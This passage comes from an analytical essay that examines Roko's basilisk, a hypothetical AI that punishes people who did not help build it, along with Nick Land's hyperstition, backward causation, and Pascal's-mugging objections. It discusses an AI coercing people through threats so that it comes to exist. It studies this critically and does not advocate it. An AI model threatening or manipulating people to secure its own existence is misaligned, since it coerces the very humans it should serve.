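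But the threat also depends on how Alice responds. If she refuses whatever she reads, the punishing program earns Bob −1 and the harmless one earns him 0, so he has no reason to punish. Alice has a reason to pay only if Bob would punish, which he has a reason to do only if she would pay. It is consistent for her to pay a punishing Bob and also consistent for her to ignore a harmless one, just as belief and disbelief in the AI were both self-consistent in the funding example. Roko's fifth and sixth steps describe the first of these worlds but don't explain why we would be in that one rather than the second.

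### An AI that needs its victims

In the wiki's example, Alice is "certain that Bob will someday exist", and her money only makes him richer. The AI, by contrast, wants people to help bring it into existence. Bob can spend the money after he starts running, but an AI that is already running has what it wanted. In Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, commenters object that once the agent exists, "it can't affect the probability of its existence".

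The difference matters to Alice too. If Bob will exist only if she pays, then nobody will be there to punish her for refusing. Even if she is sure that he would be a punisher, she would be spending 10 to create the only being who could hurt her. A reader commenting on the wiki page makes the same point about the AI: "Roko's basilisk cannot exist if humans do not cooperate to create it."

This does not quite defeat the argument, since no single donor decides whether the AI will exist. Suppose 1,000 people have heard of the AI. It will come to exist if at least 600 of them pay 10 each, and it will then punish everyone who did not pay, so that each of them loses 100. A person who pays loses 10 whatever the others do. If she refuses, she loses 100 if at least 600 of the others pay, and nothing otherwise. Paying is therefore worthwhile for her only if she thinks it more than 10% likely that at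 least 600 others will pay.

If everyone then pays because each expects the rest to, the AI comes to exist and they all lose 10. If nobody pays, the AI never exists and nobody loses anything. All 1,000 people would prefer the second outcome, but they can end up with the first because they distrust one another. The structure is much like that of the trust dilemma between two countries, except that here people distrust their fellow victims instead of a rival.

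The same reader suggested that an AI which also rewarded its builders would bring back the pressure to help. A reward would certainly increase that pressure. If the AI gave a reward worth 100 to everyone who had paid, the threshold in the example would fall from 10% to roughly 5%. But someone who was confident that too few others would pay would still refuse, because she would expect there to be no AI to reward her.

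So a threat of this kind can help create the AI, but only by influencing people who already think that enough others may build it. That expectation has to come from something other than the threat, such as news of rival laboratories, and it has to be less than certain. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on AI, arguing that if an all-powerful AI is "inevitable" it will punish those who did not help. He may have reason to be afraid, but if the AI really is inevitable, it will exist even without his help.

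Roko's post fits neither case neatly. He wrote that the threat would "increase the chances" of a good outcome, which makes the AI's existence depend on the donors. But an AI that merely wants to exist sooner is more like Bob, because it will exist anyway and the donors change only the date. The threat is easier to understand in that version, but the self-fulfilling prophecy is then only that the AI will exist by a certain date, such as 2040, rather than that it will exist at all.

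### What Roko concluded

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, although in the popular version he argued that people had better help build it. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points to an exchange in the original comments in which a reader called Gerard objected that threats of torture would produce a mob storming the gates of Yudkowsky's institute instead of more donations. Roko replied: "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to threaten people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

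Bensinger describes the misreading as a confusion between the statement "P implies Q" and the argument "P; therefore Q". Someone who says "if you eat that mushroom, you will die" is not predicting a death, and is probably trying to stop anyone from eating it. Roko's argument has the same form:

- If we build an AI that pursues CEV, it will torture people who gave too little.
- We should not build an AI that would do that.
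- Therefore we should not build an AI that pursues CEV.

The retellings keep the conditional but replace the second line with "such an AI is coming". The torture then becomes a prediction, and helping the AI becomes the way to avoid it. Bensinger quotes the website Outer Places, which told readers that Roko wanted everyone to "be working to appease an omnipotent AI". He also complains that RationalWiki called the basilisk "an argument used" to get people to donate but gave no example of anyone using it that way. He suspects that other sites then copied the claim.

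Bensinger is right about the conclusion, but the popular version has some basis in what Roko wrote. Roko held that people who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give, and he offered them a cheap way to satisfy the AI. On the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a lottery happens in some branch of reality. A donor could therefore buy a ticket, firmly commit herself to giving away any winnings, and count on some version of herself to become a billionaire and pay. According to RationalWiki, Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this. If so, he took the threat seriously enough to act on it, even while arguing against creating the AI that would make it.

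Roko's conclusion matters more to the loop than his lottery ticket does. He expected a powerful AI, feared it, and then tried to persuade people to build a different one. If they had listened, his prophecy would have been self-defeating. Alice doesn't have this option because she can only read Bob's program, whereas some of the people the AI would threaten might be able to write the AI's program. Yudkowsky later wrote that if he had expected some design to torture people in this way, "then I would just build a different AI instead".

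### The deletion, and the claim that thinking makes it likelier

Yudkowsky answered Roko's post angrily, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers not to think about a superintelligence blackmailing them in so much detail that it gains a motive to follow through. RationalWiki reports that he deleted the post and its comments within four hours. He also banned the subject from LessWrong, and the ban lasted about five years, until October 2015.

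Many outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later denied this on Reddit, saying he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong but feared that some unknown variant might work. He thought such ideas could not benefit anyone, so he saw no reason to leave them where people would read them. His first objection to the argument is that the AI gains nothing from punishing people once it exists. He has since called the deletion "a huge mistake". The ban drew far more attention to the post and stopped LessWrong's members from correcting what other people wrote about it. For several years the main account was RationalWiki's, whose editors thought Roko had been trying to promote Yudkowsky's programme.

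A claim very close to the loop appeared in these outside accounts. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that knowing about the idea made it "more likely of becoming true in the real world". The writer David Auerbach gave a more careful version in *Slate* in 2014. He argued that for anyone committed to timeless decision theory, "thinking about this sort of trade literally makes it more likely to happen", because if the AI saw that blackmail would get such a person to help, it would blackmail her. He wrote that "the problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you", and he did not think the AI was certain, or even likely, to exist.

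Auerbach's claim is partly right. Alice cannot respond to Bob's program unless she thinks about it, so thinking is necessary for the threat to work, but it is not enough. If she studies the program for years and would refuse whatever she found, Bob has no reason to punish her. He has a reason only if she is willing to give in. Auerbach's claim therefore holds only for people who would give in, and he assumes that followers of timeless decision theory would. LessWrong's wiki page disputes this. A theory that allows agents to keep promises to each other against their own interest does not have to make them yield to threats, and nobody has formally shown that agents following this kind of theory would yield.

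Even if someone would give in to the threat, thinking about the AI makes the blackmail more likely, but it makes the AI itself more likely only if her help affects whether anyone builds it. Auerbach's sentence is about the trade between the AI and its victim. Readers who take it to mean that thinking about the AI brings it about have added a step that he did not defend.

Roko left LessWrong after the deletion and removed all his posts and comments. He came back briefly a few months later to write that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He described them as a source of potential harm to himself, with a small probability but "not a very small one", more like 1 in 500. At those odds, Alice would not accept a loss of 10 to avoid a punishment of 100. The punishment would have to exceed 5,000, so at Roko's own estimate the argument depends on how terrible the punishment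 is. In 2020 he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and accepted that a standard objection to the wager defeats both.

In Doom Debates' *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (2025), a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Roko argued that it is easy to give an AI the right goals. He thought that the chaos and fighting around the building of a superintelligence could well destroy humanity in the near term, but that continuing without AI was even more dangerous. That is a reason to build a powerful AI out of fear of a future without it, and it would apply even if no AI ever punished anyone.

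## The view that the future acts on the present

In Roko's argument, people predict what an AI would do, and every cause still comes before its effect. The English philosopher Nick Land holds that the future itself acts on the present, and that an artificial intelligence that does not exist yet has been influencing capitalism throughout its history. If he is right, the loop involves backward causation.

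### Land's invasion from the future

Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) in 1995. He left academia in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. His readers now include people who fund AI. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has called Land one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

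Land's central statement of his view is in his 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, reprinted in the collection *Fanged Noumena* (2011). He writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The invader must build itself "entirely from its enemy's resources", which seems to mean human labour, money and wants.

Land's prose is hard to follow, but his argument can be reconstructed. He starts from the difference between negative and positive feedback. Negative feedback counteracts change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a room that is too warm. In positive feedback, a change produces more of the same change. Land sees capitalism as a process of positive feedback, in which money buys machines that make more money. Following the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, he thinks of desire as something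 that runs through both people and machines. On this view, a financier trying to double ten billion dollars is acting as part of a process that would go on without him, rather than out of personal greed.

Land thinks that "control circuits passing through outcomes yet to come" guide processes like this. A heating system set to 20 degrees behaves a little as if the temperature it has not yet reached were steering it. Land seems to think capitalism is similarly steered by its destination, a machine intelligence that no longer needs people. He denies that mechanical causation or purpose, as usually understood, can account for this.

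Land's most helpful illustration comes from the origin of life. Natural selection needs complex molecules to work on, but it is hard to see how they could have arisen without selection. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals came first. In his account, the crystals varied and copied themselves, and in doing so assembled parts of DNA, which eventually took over the copying and no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Land quotes, thought that something similar is now happening, with human beings as the clay. Everything in this comparison runs forwards in time, since the clay could produce DNA without any influence from the plants and animals that came later.

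In *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, a study of Land's philosophy of time, Moioli (2020) finds two basic claims in Land's work, that the future is as fully given as the past and that it can interfere with the present. Moioli adds that Land rejects the naive idea of time travel. But Land seems to mean more than that people think about the future. According to The New World, he now says that our common culture has been "meticulously edited by intelligences that we are yet to fully encounter".

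### Hyperstition

The CCRU called a fiction that makes itself real a "hyperstition". Land's example is a financial rumour, which can wreck a market whether or not it is true. This example works the same way as Merton's bank run. Moioli says that a hyperstition differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy in its relation to time. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief held now leads to a later event, whereas in a hyperstition the later event is supposed to have shaped the fiction that announced it.

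The CCRU's favourite case was William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), which described a "cyberspace" resembling the World Wide Web before the web existed. But Moioli concedes that there is no proof that the internet's developers drew on Gibson, and that the novel counts as the web's ancestor only in hindsight. This makes it a poor example even of an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires people to have acted on the prediction. If resemblance alone made the novel a hyperstition, the term would also cover any science fiction that predicted something correctly by luck.

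Members of the CCRU disagreed about the nature of hyperstition, the concept they had invented. Luciana Parisi described it as a way of working with the future as it exists in the present, which Moioli takes to mean the image that people now have of the future. Land, on Moioli's reading, finds this too human-centred because he thinks the future is in some sense already there. Unlike Parisi's version, Land's apparently requires more than ordinary causes.

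Martel (2021), in *The Hegemony of Hyperstition*, gives a more modest reading of the claim that ideas are "smuggled" into culture from the future. Once a technology exists, the period when people were only beginning to think of it looks like the start of its history. That is true, but it is a fact about how we describe the earlier period. For example, a woman in Ulm gave birth to the discoverer of relativity in 1879. Nobody could have described the birth that way until decades later, and the discovery had no effect on the birth. Moioli quotes Land's remark that once a fiction becomes real, it has in a sense always been real. The remark is harmless if Land means only that later events allow us to describe earlier ones in new ways.

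### Pythia and neo-fatalism

Writers on online forums about AI have recently revived Land's ideas under two names, "Pythia" and "neo-fatalism".

Pythia, named after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi, is the AI that would be left at the end of a long competition for power. Agents that put all their effort into gaining power outgrow those that divide their effort, so they win in the long run. People who hold this view accept that nothing literally travels back in time, but they say the future can still act on the present through prediction. Someone who expects to regret eating a second packet of crisps puts it out of reach, so a later regret seems to have caused an earlier act. The researcher Scott Garrabrant says more boldly that agency is time travel and that the consequence of an action causes the action.

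The crisps example counts against this way of talking. If the packet stays out of reach, she never eats the crisps and never regrets it, and a regret that never happens cannot have caused anything. She acted on her prediction, which she based on earlier packets.

The idea of Pythia adds to the self-fulfilling prophecy the claim that competition selects for a power-seeking AI whatever anybody believes about it. That may be true, but it makes belief less important, because an AI that outcompetes everything else could do so even if nobody had ever imagined it. Those who warn of Pythia also do not think it inevitable, since people might build an AI that protects other values and is stable enough to suppress such competitors.

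Neo-fatalism is the view that a system can acquire a fate that nobody set and that was open at the start. Its main illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. After three red draws, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, so the chance that the next ball is red is 80%. After three blue draws, it is 20%. After a thousand draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, although every share was equally likely at the start.

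The early draws settled the urn's proportion at, say, 73% red, and nothing in the future pulled it there, though someone who first saw the urn after it had settled might think it had always been heading for that figure. Neo-fatalists think that societies can behave in the same way, and that the people in them may experience the result as an outside force because each person is reacting to all the others. This goes beyond a self-fulfilling prophecy because it doesn't require a prophecy. Laboratories could settle into building a powerful AI by copying one another step by step, without any of them having forecast it.

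Neo-fatalists like to say that the future and the present interact, but they allow sceptics to take this as a claim about how people perceive the future. So neither of the recent versions needs an effect that comes before its cause.

### The bilking argument

Land's own claim seems to need a cause that comes after its effect, and philosophers had been arguing about whether that is possible for forty years before he made it. In a 1954 debate, Michael Dummett defended backward causation and Antony Flew argued that it was contradictory. Two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), Max Black published what philosophers now call the bilking argument (to bilk someone is to cheat them).

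Suppose somebody claims that an AI which starts running in 2035 causes officials to fear it in 2026. We can wait until the end of 2026 and see whether the officials are afraid. If they are, we stop everyone from building the AI, and the fear has occurred without its supposed cause. If they are not, we build the AI, which then runs in 2035 without having caused the fear. *Bilking the bilking argument* (Roache, 2009) states the first case in general form: if we wait for the earlier event and then prevent the later one, we have shown that the later one did not cause the earlier.

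If every such attempt fails, an AI follows whenever officials are afraid, however hard people try to prevent it. The natural explanation is then that the fear leads to the AI, for instance by panicking governments into a race. This is an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the cause comes before the effect. The case for backward causation therefore appears to fail whether or not the attempts succeed.

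The argument is less decisive than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a successful intervention is evidence only about the occasion on which somebody intervened. If we stop the AI, then no AI caused this particular fear. If nobody had stopped it, the AI might still have caused a fear of the same kind, much as a match starts one fire and lightning another. This is logically correct, but it doesn't do much to support the loop. Ordinary causes were enough to frighten the officials whose AI never arrived, so it is hard to see why a further cause in 2035 would be needed.

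A defender could also say that if the AI caused the fear, anyone who tries to prevent the AI must fail. According to the encyclopedia entry, this sounds odd, but less so if backward causation occurs only in processes that people cannot control. Building an AI is unlikely to be such a process, because it takes years and uses money, chips and electricity, any of which people could withhold.

Dummett gave his own reply in "Bringing About the Past" (1964). He imagines a tribe whose young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and take two days to return. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is over. We might try to talk him out of it by asking him to dance after he has heard that the men were cowards. If he dances and the men were in fact cowards, he has to admit that dancing does not guarantee bravery. But he might find each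 time that he is unable to dance, or that he dances and the report turns out to be wrong. If this kept happening, Dummett thought, it would not be absurd for the chief to keep dancing so that the men would have been brave.

The chief has to give up at least one of three beliefs: that dancing goes with bravery, that he is free to dance whenever he likes, and that he can find out before he dances, independently of what he intends to do, whether the men were brave. The third is fairly easy for him to give up, because he is in the village and the hunt was two days' journey away.

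Dummett's defence is much harder to apply to AI, because anyone can find out whether officials in 2026 are afraid by asking them or reading their speeches. Someone who wants to use the defence therefore has to give up the second belief instead, and say that once people have become afraid, they are not really free to leave the AI unbuilt. Nobody has shown this, and it is close to what the loop argument was meant to prove.

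### Loops that nothing explains

An AI that caused the fear which led to its own construction would be part of a causal loop, a chain of causes that closes on itself. Lewis (1976) argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that such loops are possible. In his example, a time traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine. The younger man remembers the instructions, builds the machine years later and travels back to pass them on. Lewis accepted that each step in this loop can be explained but the loop as a whole cannot, since nobody ever worked out the instructions.

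The same kind of loop could involve an AI. In 2035 the AI sends its own design back to 2026, and researchers follow the design to build the AI, which starts running in 2035. Every event has a cause, but nothing explains where the design came from. Lewis thought this strange but not impossible. He noted that most people already accept that some things have no explanation, such as the Big Bang and the decay of a tritium atom.

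In an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, we can say where the expectation came from. People in 2026 got the idea of a powerful AI from novels, films, companies' announcements and the machines they already had. The chain of causes starts with these sources, so strictly speaking it is not a loop. The expectation produces a machine, which is a different thing from the expectation itself.

Lewis allowed that people could affect the past but not change it. His character Tim travels back to 1920 and, in 1921, tries to shoot his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. Tim has a good rifle and a clear view, but he will fail, because otherwise Grandfather would both die and not die in 1921. Moioli reports that for Land the future "transforms" the past, and that by "the past" he means our present as seen from later. This claim is contradictory if it means that the AI of 2035 turns a 2026 in which nobody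 feared it into one in which people did. It is consistent if the AI only helps cause the events that 2026 contained all along.

Tim is also as able to shoot as any other marksman, in the everyday sense of "able", even though he doesn't shoot. People inside a consistent loop may be able to stop the AI in the same sense, so the loop doesn't show that they are helpless.

Backward causation also requires eternalism, the view that future events are as real as present ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event in 2035 can cause something in 2026 only if it is as real as the events of 2026. Someone who thinks that only the present exists, or only the past and present, has to reject backward causation. Land's claim that the future is already given provides the required view of time. But it doesn't imply that the future interferes with the present, because an eternalist can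 consistently hold that every cause comes before its effect.

Hugh Mellor argued in 1991 that logic alone rules out causal loops. He defined a cause as something that raises the chance of its effect, and imagined a world in which chains of events that return to their starting point are exactly as common as chains that return to its opposite. In that world, the starting event *a* does not raise the chance of its supposed effect *b*, so it cannot be a cause of *b*. The encyclopedia entry reasonably objects that the argument depends on the equal numbers, which Mellor simply assumed.

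The entry then offers a model of its own to show that a loop is consistent. We can put it in terms of AI. Let *A* be "the AI comes to exist" and *B* "people fear it beforehand". Suppose that out of 100 possible histories 70 contain both, 10 contain only the AI, 10 contain only the fear, and 10 contain neither. Then

P(*A* | *B*) = 70/80 = 0.875 and P(*A* | not *B*) = 10/20 = 0.5,

so fear makes the AI more likely. Because the numbers are symmetrical, P(*B* | *A*) is also 0.875 and P(*B* | not *A*) is 0.5, so the AI makes the fear more likely too. The entry concludes that causal loops are possible.

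These figures show less than that, because whenever *B* raises the probability of *A*, *A* also raises the probability of *B*. Wet streets make it more likely that it has rained, but they don't cause rain. The model shows that raising a probability, at least when we calculate it from frequencies in this way, is too weak a definition of causing. For the same reason, no record of fear and AI occurring together could show that the influence runs backwards.

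Lewis's own theory of causation may also allow less backward causation than he supposed. On that theory, roughly, an event in 2035 caused one in 2026 if the earlier event would not have happened without the later one. To decide what would have happened, we look at the possible worlds most like ours. Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, confirms that this works for a whole person sent back to 1955. If the traveller had never set out, he would not have appeared, because billions of atoms appearing together from nowhere would be a huge breach of natural law. But Wasserman worries about the case of a single electron, whose appearance from nowhere would be only a small breach. Lewis's rules allow a small breach if it gives a longer stretch of history that matches our own. They therefore seem to imply that the electron would have appeared even if no one had sent it, so sending it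 did not cause its appearance.

An official's thought in 2026 seems closer to the electron case than to the time traveller case, because it might require only a few neurons to fire differently. On Lewis's rules, the thought would probably have occurred without the AI, in which case the AI did not cause it. People also have plenty of ordinary reasons to think about AI, so the thought need not break any law of nature.

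Backward causation is not plainly contradictory, and attempts to refute it by logic alone have not clearly succeeded, but this is no evidence that it happens. Physicists and philosophers have sometimes proposed it to make sense of quantum entanglement, and in the 1960s and 1970s physicists discussed faster-than-light particles that might carry signals into the past. These proposals do not involve an AI putting ideas into people's heads, and nobody has offered any evidence for that.

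### Putting the idea in place of the AI

A reader can test how much a claim depends on backward causation by replacing each mention of the future AI with "people's present idea of the AI" and seeing what is lost.

421's popular account, *Hyperstitions and Cognitohazard*, describes the basilisk as an evil AI "capable of time travel" that could kill people in the past for not helping to build it. Roko's post contained no time travel. If we substitute the present idea of the AI for the future AI as the cause, the story becomes one in which people hear about the AI, become frightened, and in some cases help to build it. This version leaves out only the killings in the past, which nobody has observed. The article in effect makes this substitution when it concludes that getting people to build a genocidal AI might not be very difficult, since one would only have to threaten them believably. Someone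 could make that threat today, without any action from the future.

The same article argues that a hyperstition goes beyond a bank run, because a rumoured run and the real run it causes are two different things, whereas a hyperstition is supposed to be a single entity that brings about its own emergence. But the idea of an AI in people's heads in 2026 is also a different thing from an AI running on computers in 2035, if one ever does. The article's clearest case is Bitcoin, which it describes as having come from the future. It admits that there is no proof of a loop in time but suggests that the description is useful anyway. But we can explain all that needs explaining by saying that somebody published a design for a currency, people believed in it and bought it, and the price rose.

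Land's sentence about capitalism, by contrast, becomes false if "the future AI" is replaced with "people's present idea of AI", because the mill-owners of 1800 had no such idea. Land is describing a process that is supposed to lead to AI whatever the people in it have in mind. A fairer substitute would be "a tendency that is already at work", and *Fanged Noumena* does describe capital as a tendency. On that reading, firms that replace workers with machines drive out firms that don't, and if this continues for long enough, it ends in machines that can do everything. This is a serious hypothesis about economics, but it doesn't involve the future acting on the present.

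If the AI of 2035 is literally reaching back to 2026, then it will exist, and the only question is how it comes about. If people are instead acting on an idea of it, or a tendency is at work, the AI may never arrive. Alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, which did not exist, and the search led them to build laboratories, ruin themselves and discover some chemistry. The idea of a future AI could likewise frighten people and attract a great deal of money even if the machine is never built, and the fear would feel the same to those who had it. Talk of an invasion from the future makes a forecast sound like a report of something that has already happened.

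Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017) calls the basilisk "the most dangerous meme ever created" and uses it to tell the story of neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement with which Land later became associated. A meme, in this sense, is an idea that spreads from person to person. The term fits the basilisk, and an idea can spread this way without the future acting on the present.

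### Whether a self-producing pattern is an agent

Someone who sympathises with Land could answer that the substitution misses the point. An idea that gets people to build a machine, and spreads further with each improvement in the machine, is a pattern that keeps producing itself out of whatever people and materials are available, and not just a thought in somebody's head. We are usually willing to call something an agent if it reaches the same end by different means when circumstances change, without first asking whether it has a mind. If this pattern does so reliably, it should be treated as an agent too, and we naturally describe agents by the ends they pursue. "The AI is assembling itself" would then be a fair description.

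Treating capital as an agent can lead to good predictions, for example that if one country closes its AI laboratories, money and researchers will tend to move to another. But the argument doesn't show that the future influences the present. In a sense, oaks produce themselves by way of acorns, but no oak produced the acorn it grew from. A pattern that reproduces itself does so through a series of different individuals, each of which acts on what comes after it.

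Using the word "reliably" also requires a track record. There have been countless oaks, but no superintelligence has yet produced another, and the first would have no ancestors of its own kind. Capital does have a long record of reproducing itself, through firms that reinvest their profits. Even if we call capital an agent, it is one that exists now, and its end seems to be more capital. Land would have to show that pursuing this end leads to a superintelligence rather than stopping at machines that are merely profitable.

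Land's account, if true, would also give little support to the claim that fear creates the AI, because it is a rival explanation of why the AI comes to exist. In *Machinic Desire*, people's desire for more money and stimulation drives the process, and fear of the AI has hardly any part in it. People with those motives would go on building the AI whether or not anyone was afraid of it.

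## The view that the argument is a fallacy

Roko's argument, unlike Land's, depends on people being afraid of the AI. Its harshest critics consider it a fallacy because it gives people no good grounds for its conclusion and persuades them only because they fear such a large threat.

### A wager with invented numbers

Suppose that a reader of Roko's post thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an AI will one day punish her for not helping to build it. Let the punishment be a loss of 10¹⁵ and the cost of helping 10,000. If she refuses, her expected loss is

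10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 1,000,000,

which is a hundred times what it would cost her to help. If she wants to keep her expected loss as low as possible she should help, although she is almost certain that nobody will punish her either way.

Then she reads a good objection and lowers the chance to one in a trillion. Her expected loss from refusing falls to 1,000, so she can keep her money. But anyone can raise the expected loss to 1,000,000 again by describing a punishment a thousand times worse, without offering any evidence about AI. As long as she gives the threat any fixed chance above zero, some punishment is big enough to make refusing look worse than giving up her money.

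The critics' best point seems to be that in the basilisk argument, a more horrible punishment can make up for any loss of evidence, so the same reasoning would work equally well for a threat that someone just made up. A town, by contrast, builds flood walls because its records show how often the river floods, and it would stop building them if floods became a thousand times rarer.

The same reasoning appears in Pascal's wager, from Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* (1670). According to Philosophy Now's *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the wager holds that if there is any chance that God rewards believers with eternal happiness and punishes unbelievers with eternal suffering, the infinite stakes outweigh every finite consideration, even if God probably does not exist. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* treats the basilisk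 as a variation on this wager.

In Pascal's wager, the expected payoff of believing is infinite. Half of infinity is still infinity, so someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected payoff as someone who simply believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* concludes that Pascal's argument is apparently invalid as it stands. The wager about the AI doesn't have this flaw, because 10¹⁵ is finite and tossing a coin would only halve the reader's expected loss. Critics therefore need an objection that also works against finite threats.

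### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the finite version of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets abbreviate repeated powers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many levels. 3^^^^3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a number like this takes only a few symbols to write down, so the usual formal measures of simplicity don't make a claim much less probable for containing it. Multiplying the tiny probability that he is telling the truth by 3^^^^3 therefore still gives an enormous expected number of deaths.

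*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. He values the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which at those odds have an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

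Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a better answer. He gives the mugger perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000, since he doubts the man has so much money. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no promise is big enough to justify handing over the wallet. The mugger avoids this problem by claiming powers that can deliver any finite amount. An AI that could run simulations would be in a similar position, since it could make a punishment a thousand times longer by running the simulation for longer. It is hard to see why the longer punishment should be a thousand times less likely.

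The comparison between the basilisk and the mugger may still be unfair. *Pascal’s mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the term requires very small probabilities as well as high stakes, but that people sometimes use it when only the stakes are high. Roko's own estimate of 1 in 500 is not very small. *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans*, a post defending the threat, adds that the AI would come from our own planet, perhaps within a few decades, whereas the mugger claims to come from outside our universe.

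News that AI is improving may be a fair reason to think superintelligence more likely, but the reader's risk is the chance that an AI will exist *and* punish her in particular for not helping. If she thinks a superintelligence is 50% likely, and that if it existed there would be a one-in-ten-million chance of it punishing her for this, her risk is 1 in 20 million. Such news can at most double that figure, by raising the chance of superintelligence from 50% to 100%. Her risk also depends on what the AI would want, which she may not learn from the news.

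### What it costs to refuse

Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet. They disagree about why, because each rule that protects him gives odd advice somewhere else.

One proposal is to put a bound on how bad anything can be. If the reader counts no loss as worse than 10¹², her expected loss from refusing the AI is at most 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, so she refuses. But if she then has to choose between a certain loss of 10¹² and a 99.9% chance of losing 10¹⁵, she counts both losses as 10¹² and picks the second for the 0.1% chance of escaping, even though it will almost certainly leave her with a loss a thousand times worse. The bound also doesn't protect her at Roko's odds, since a 1-in-500 chance of losing 10¹² is still an expected loss of two billion.

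She could instead ignore every probability below, say, one in a million, but then her answer depends on how she divides up her risks. If each day's drive to work has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing her, she ignores it every morning and never wears a seat belt. Over 40 years of daily driving, the chance is about 1 in 700, which she shouldn't ignore. Someone defending the basilisk can likewise add up the probabilities for all the AIs that might ever punish her until the total passes her limit.

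A third idea is that expected loss is a poor guide to a choice she makes only once. If a billion people each faced an independent bet like hers, they would do better as a group to pay, because they would lose 10¹³ in total by paying and 10¹⁵ on average by refusing. A single reader who pays will almost certainly have wasted 10,000. According to the encyclopedia's notes, the usual case for maximising expected value comes from long runs of trials, and the result of a single gamble can be much worse than its expectation. But people also choose a career or agree to a dangerous operation only once, and someone who gives up on expected values needs another way to make those decisions.

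The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a low probability to any claim that one ordinary person can decide the fate of a vast number of others. This deals with Yudkowsky's mugger, though it might require the mugger's victim to keep disbelieving such a claim after seeing overwhelming evidence for it. It is less useful against the basilisk, which can threaten one person with a great deal of suffering without involving anyone else.

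Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he had no satisfactory solution, and that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars. One commenter on his post argued for refusing on the practical ground that news of the payment would spread and soon attract other muggers.

### Rival AIs

One objection to the wager, which The Philosophers' Magazine traces to Denis Diderot, is that Pascal's reasoning supports other gods equally well. This objection doesn't require any new rule about small probabilities. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection defeats it.

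The most troublesome gods are those who punish believers. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven, and *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a God who hides to test people's scepticism and tortures anyone who still believes in him. The philosopher Michael Martin proposed a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him. Roth's (2022) short story *Roko's Wager* applies the idea to AI, with a basilisk that takes revenge on the developers who helped it because they brought it into a "world of boredom and pain". A second AI could also hate the first and punish everyone who worked for it.

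Let *p* be the chance that an AI will punish the reader if she refuses to help, and *r* the chance that one will punish her if she helps. For simplicity, suppose that her own choice changes neither number and that both punishments are a loss of 10¹⁵. Refusing then costs her *p* × 10¹⁵ on average, and helping costs 10,000 + *r* × 10¹⁵. Helping is better only if

(*p* − *r*) × 10¹⁵ > 10,000,

that is, if *p* is greater than *r* by more than 10⁻¹¹.

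If both chances are one in a billion, the threats cancel out and she saves 10,000 by refusing. With *p* at one in a billion, she should still refuse unless the AI that punishes refusers is at least about 1% more likely than the AI that punishes helpers. Nobody has estimated either chance to within a factor of a thousand, let alone 1%.

Making the punishments worse no longer helps the argument. If both are 10¹⁸, the difference between *p* and *r* needed to justify helping shrinks to 0.001%, but an equal difference in the other direction would be just as strong a reason not to help. Yudkowsky saw, when he wrote about the mugger, that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, tiny differences between them would dominate the choices of a machine that always decided by calculation. Critics who say that the rival AIs "cancel out" are therefore claiming more than they can show. They only need to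 say that the conclusion depends on *p* − *r*, and that Roko's argument includes no estimate of that difference.

Defenders of Pascal sometimes answer that the various gods may all be content with some core of belief, in which case it doesn't matter which of them exists. *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals (proper one)*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers the equivalent for AI, which is that any future AI would benefit from donations to AI research. If all the AIs wanted this help, the reader's choice would be easier. But a perverse AI doesn't want it, and if the first superintelligence prevents any others from arising, a donation that brings one AI closer makes its rivals less likely.

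### Whether the basilisk is likelier than its rivals

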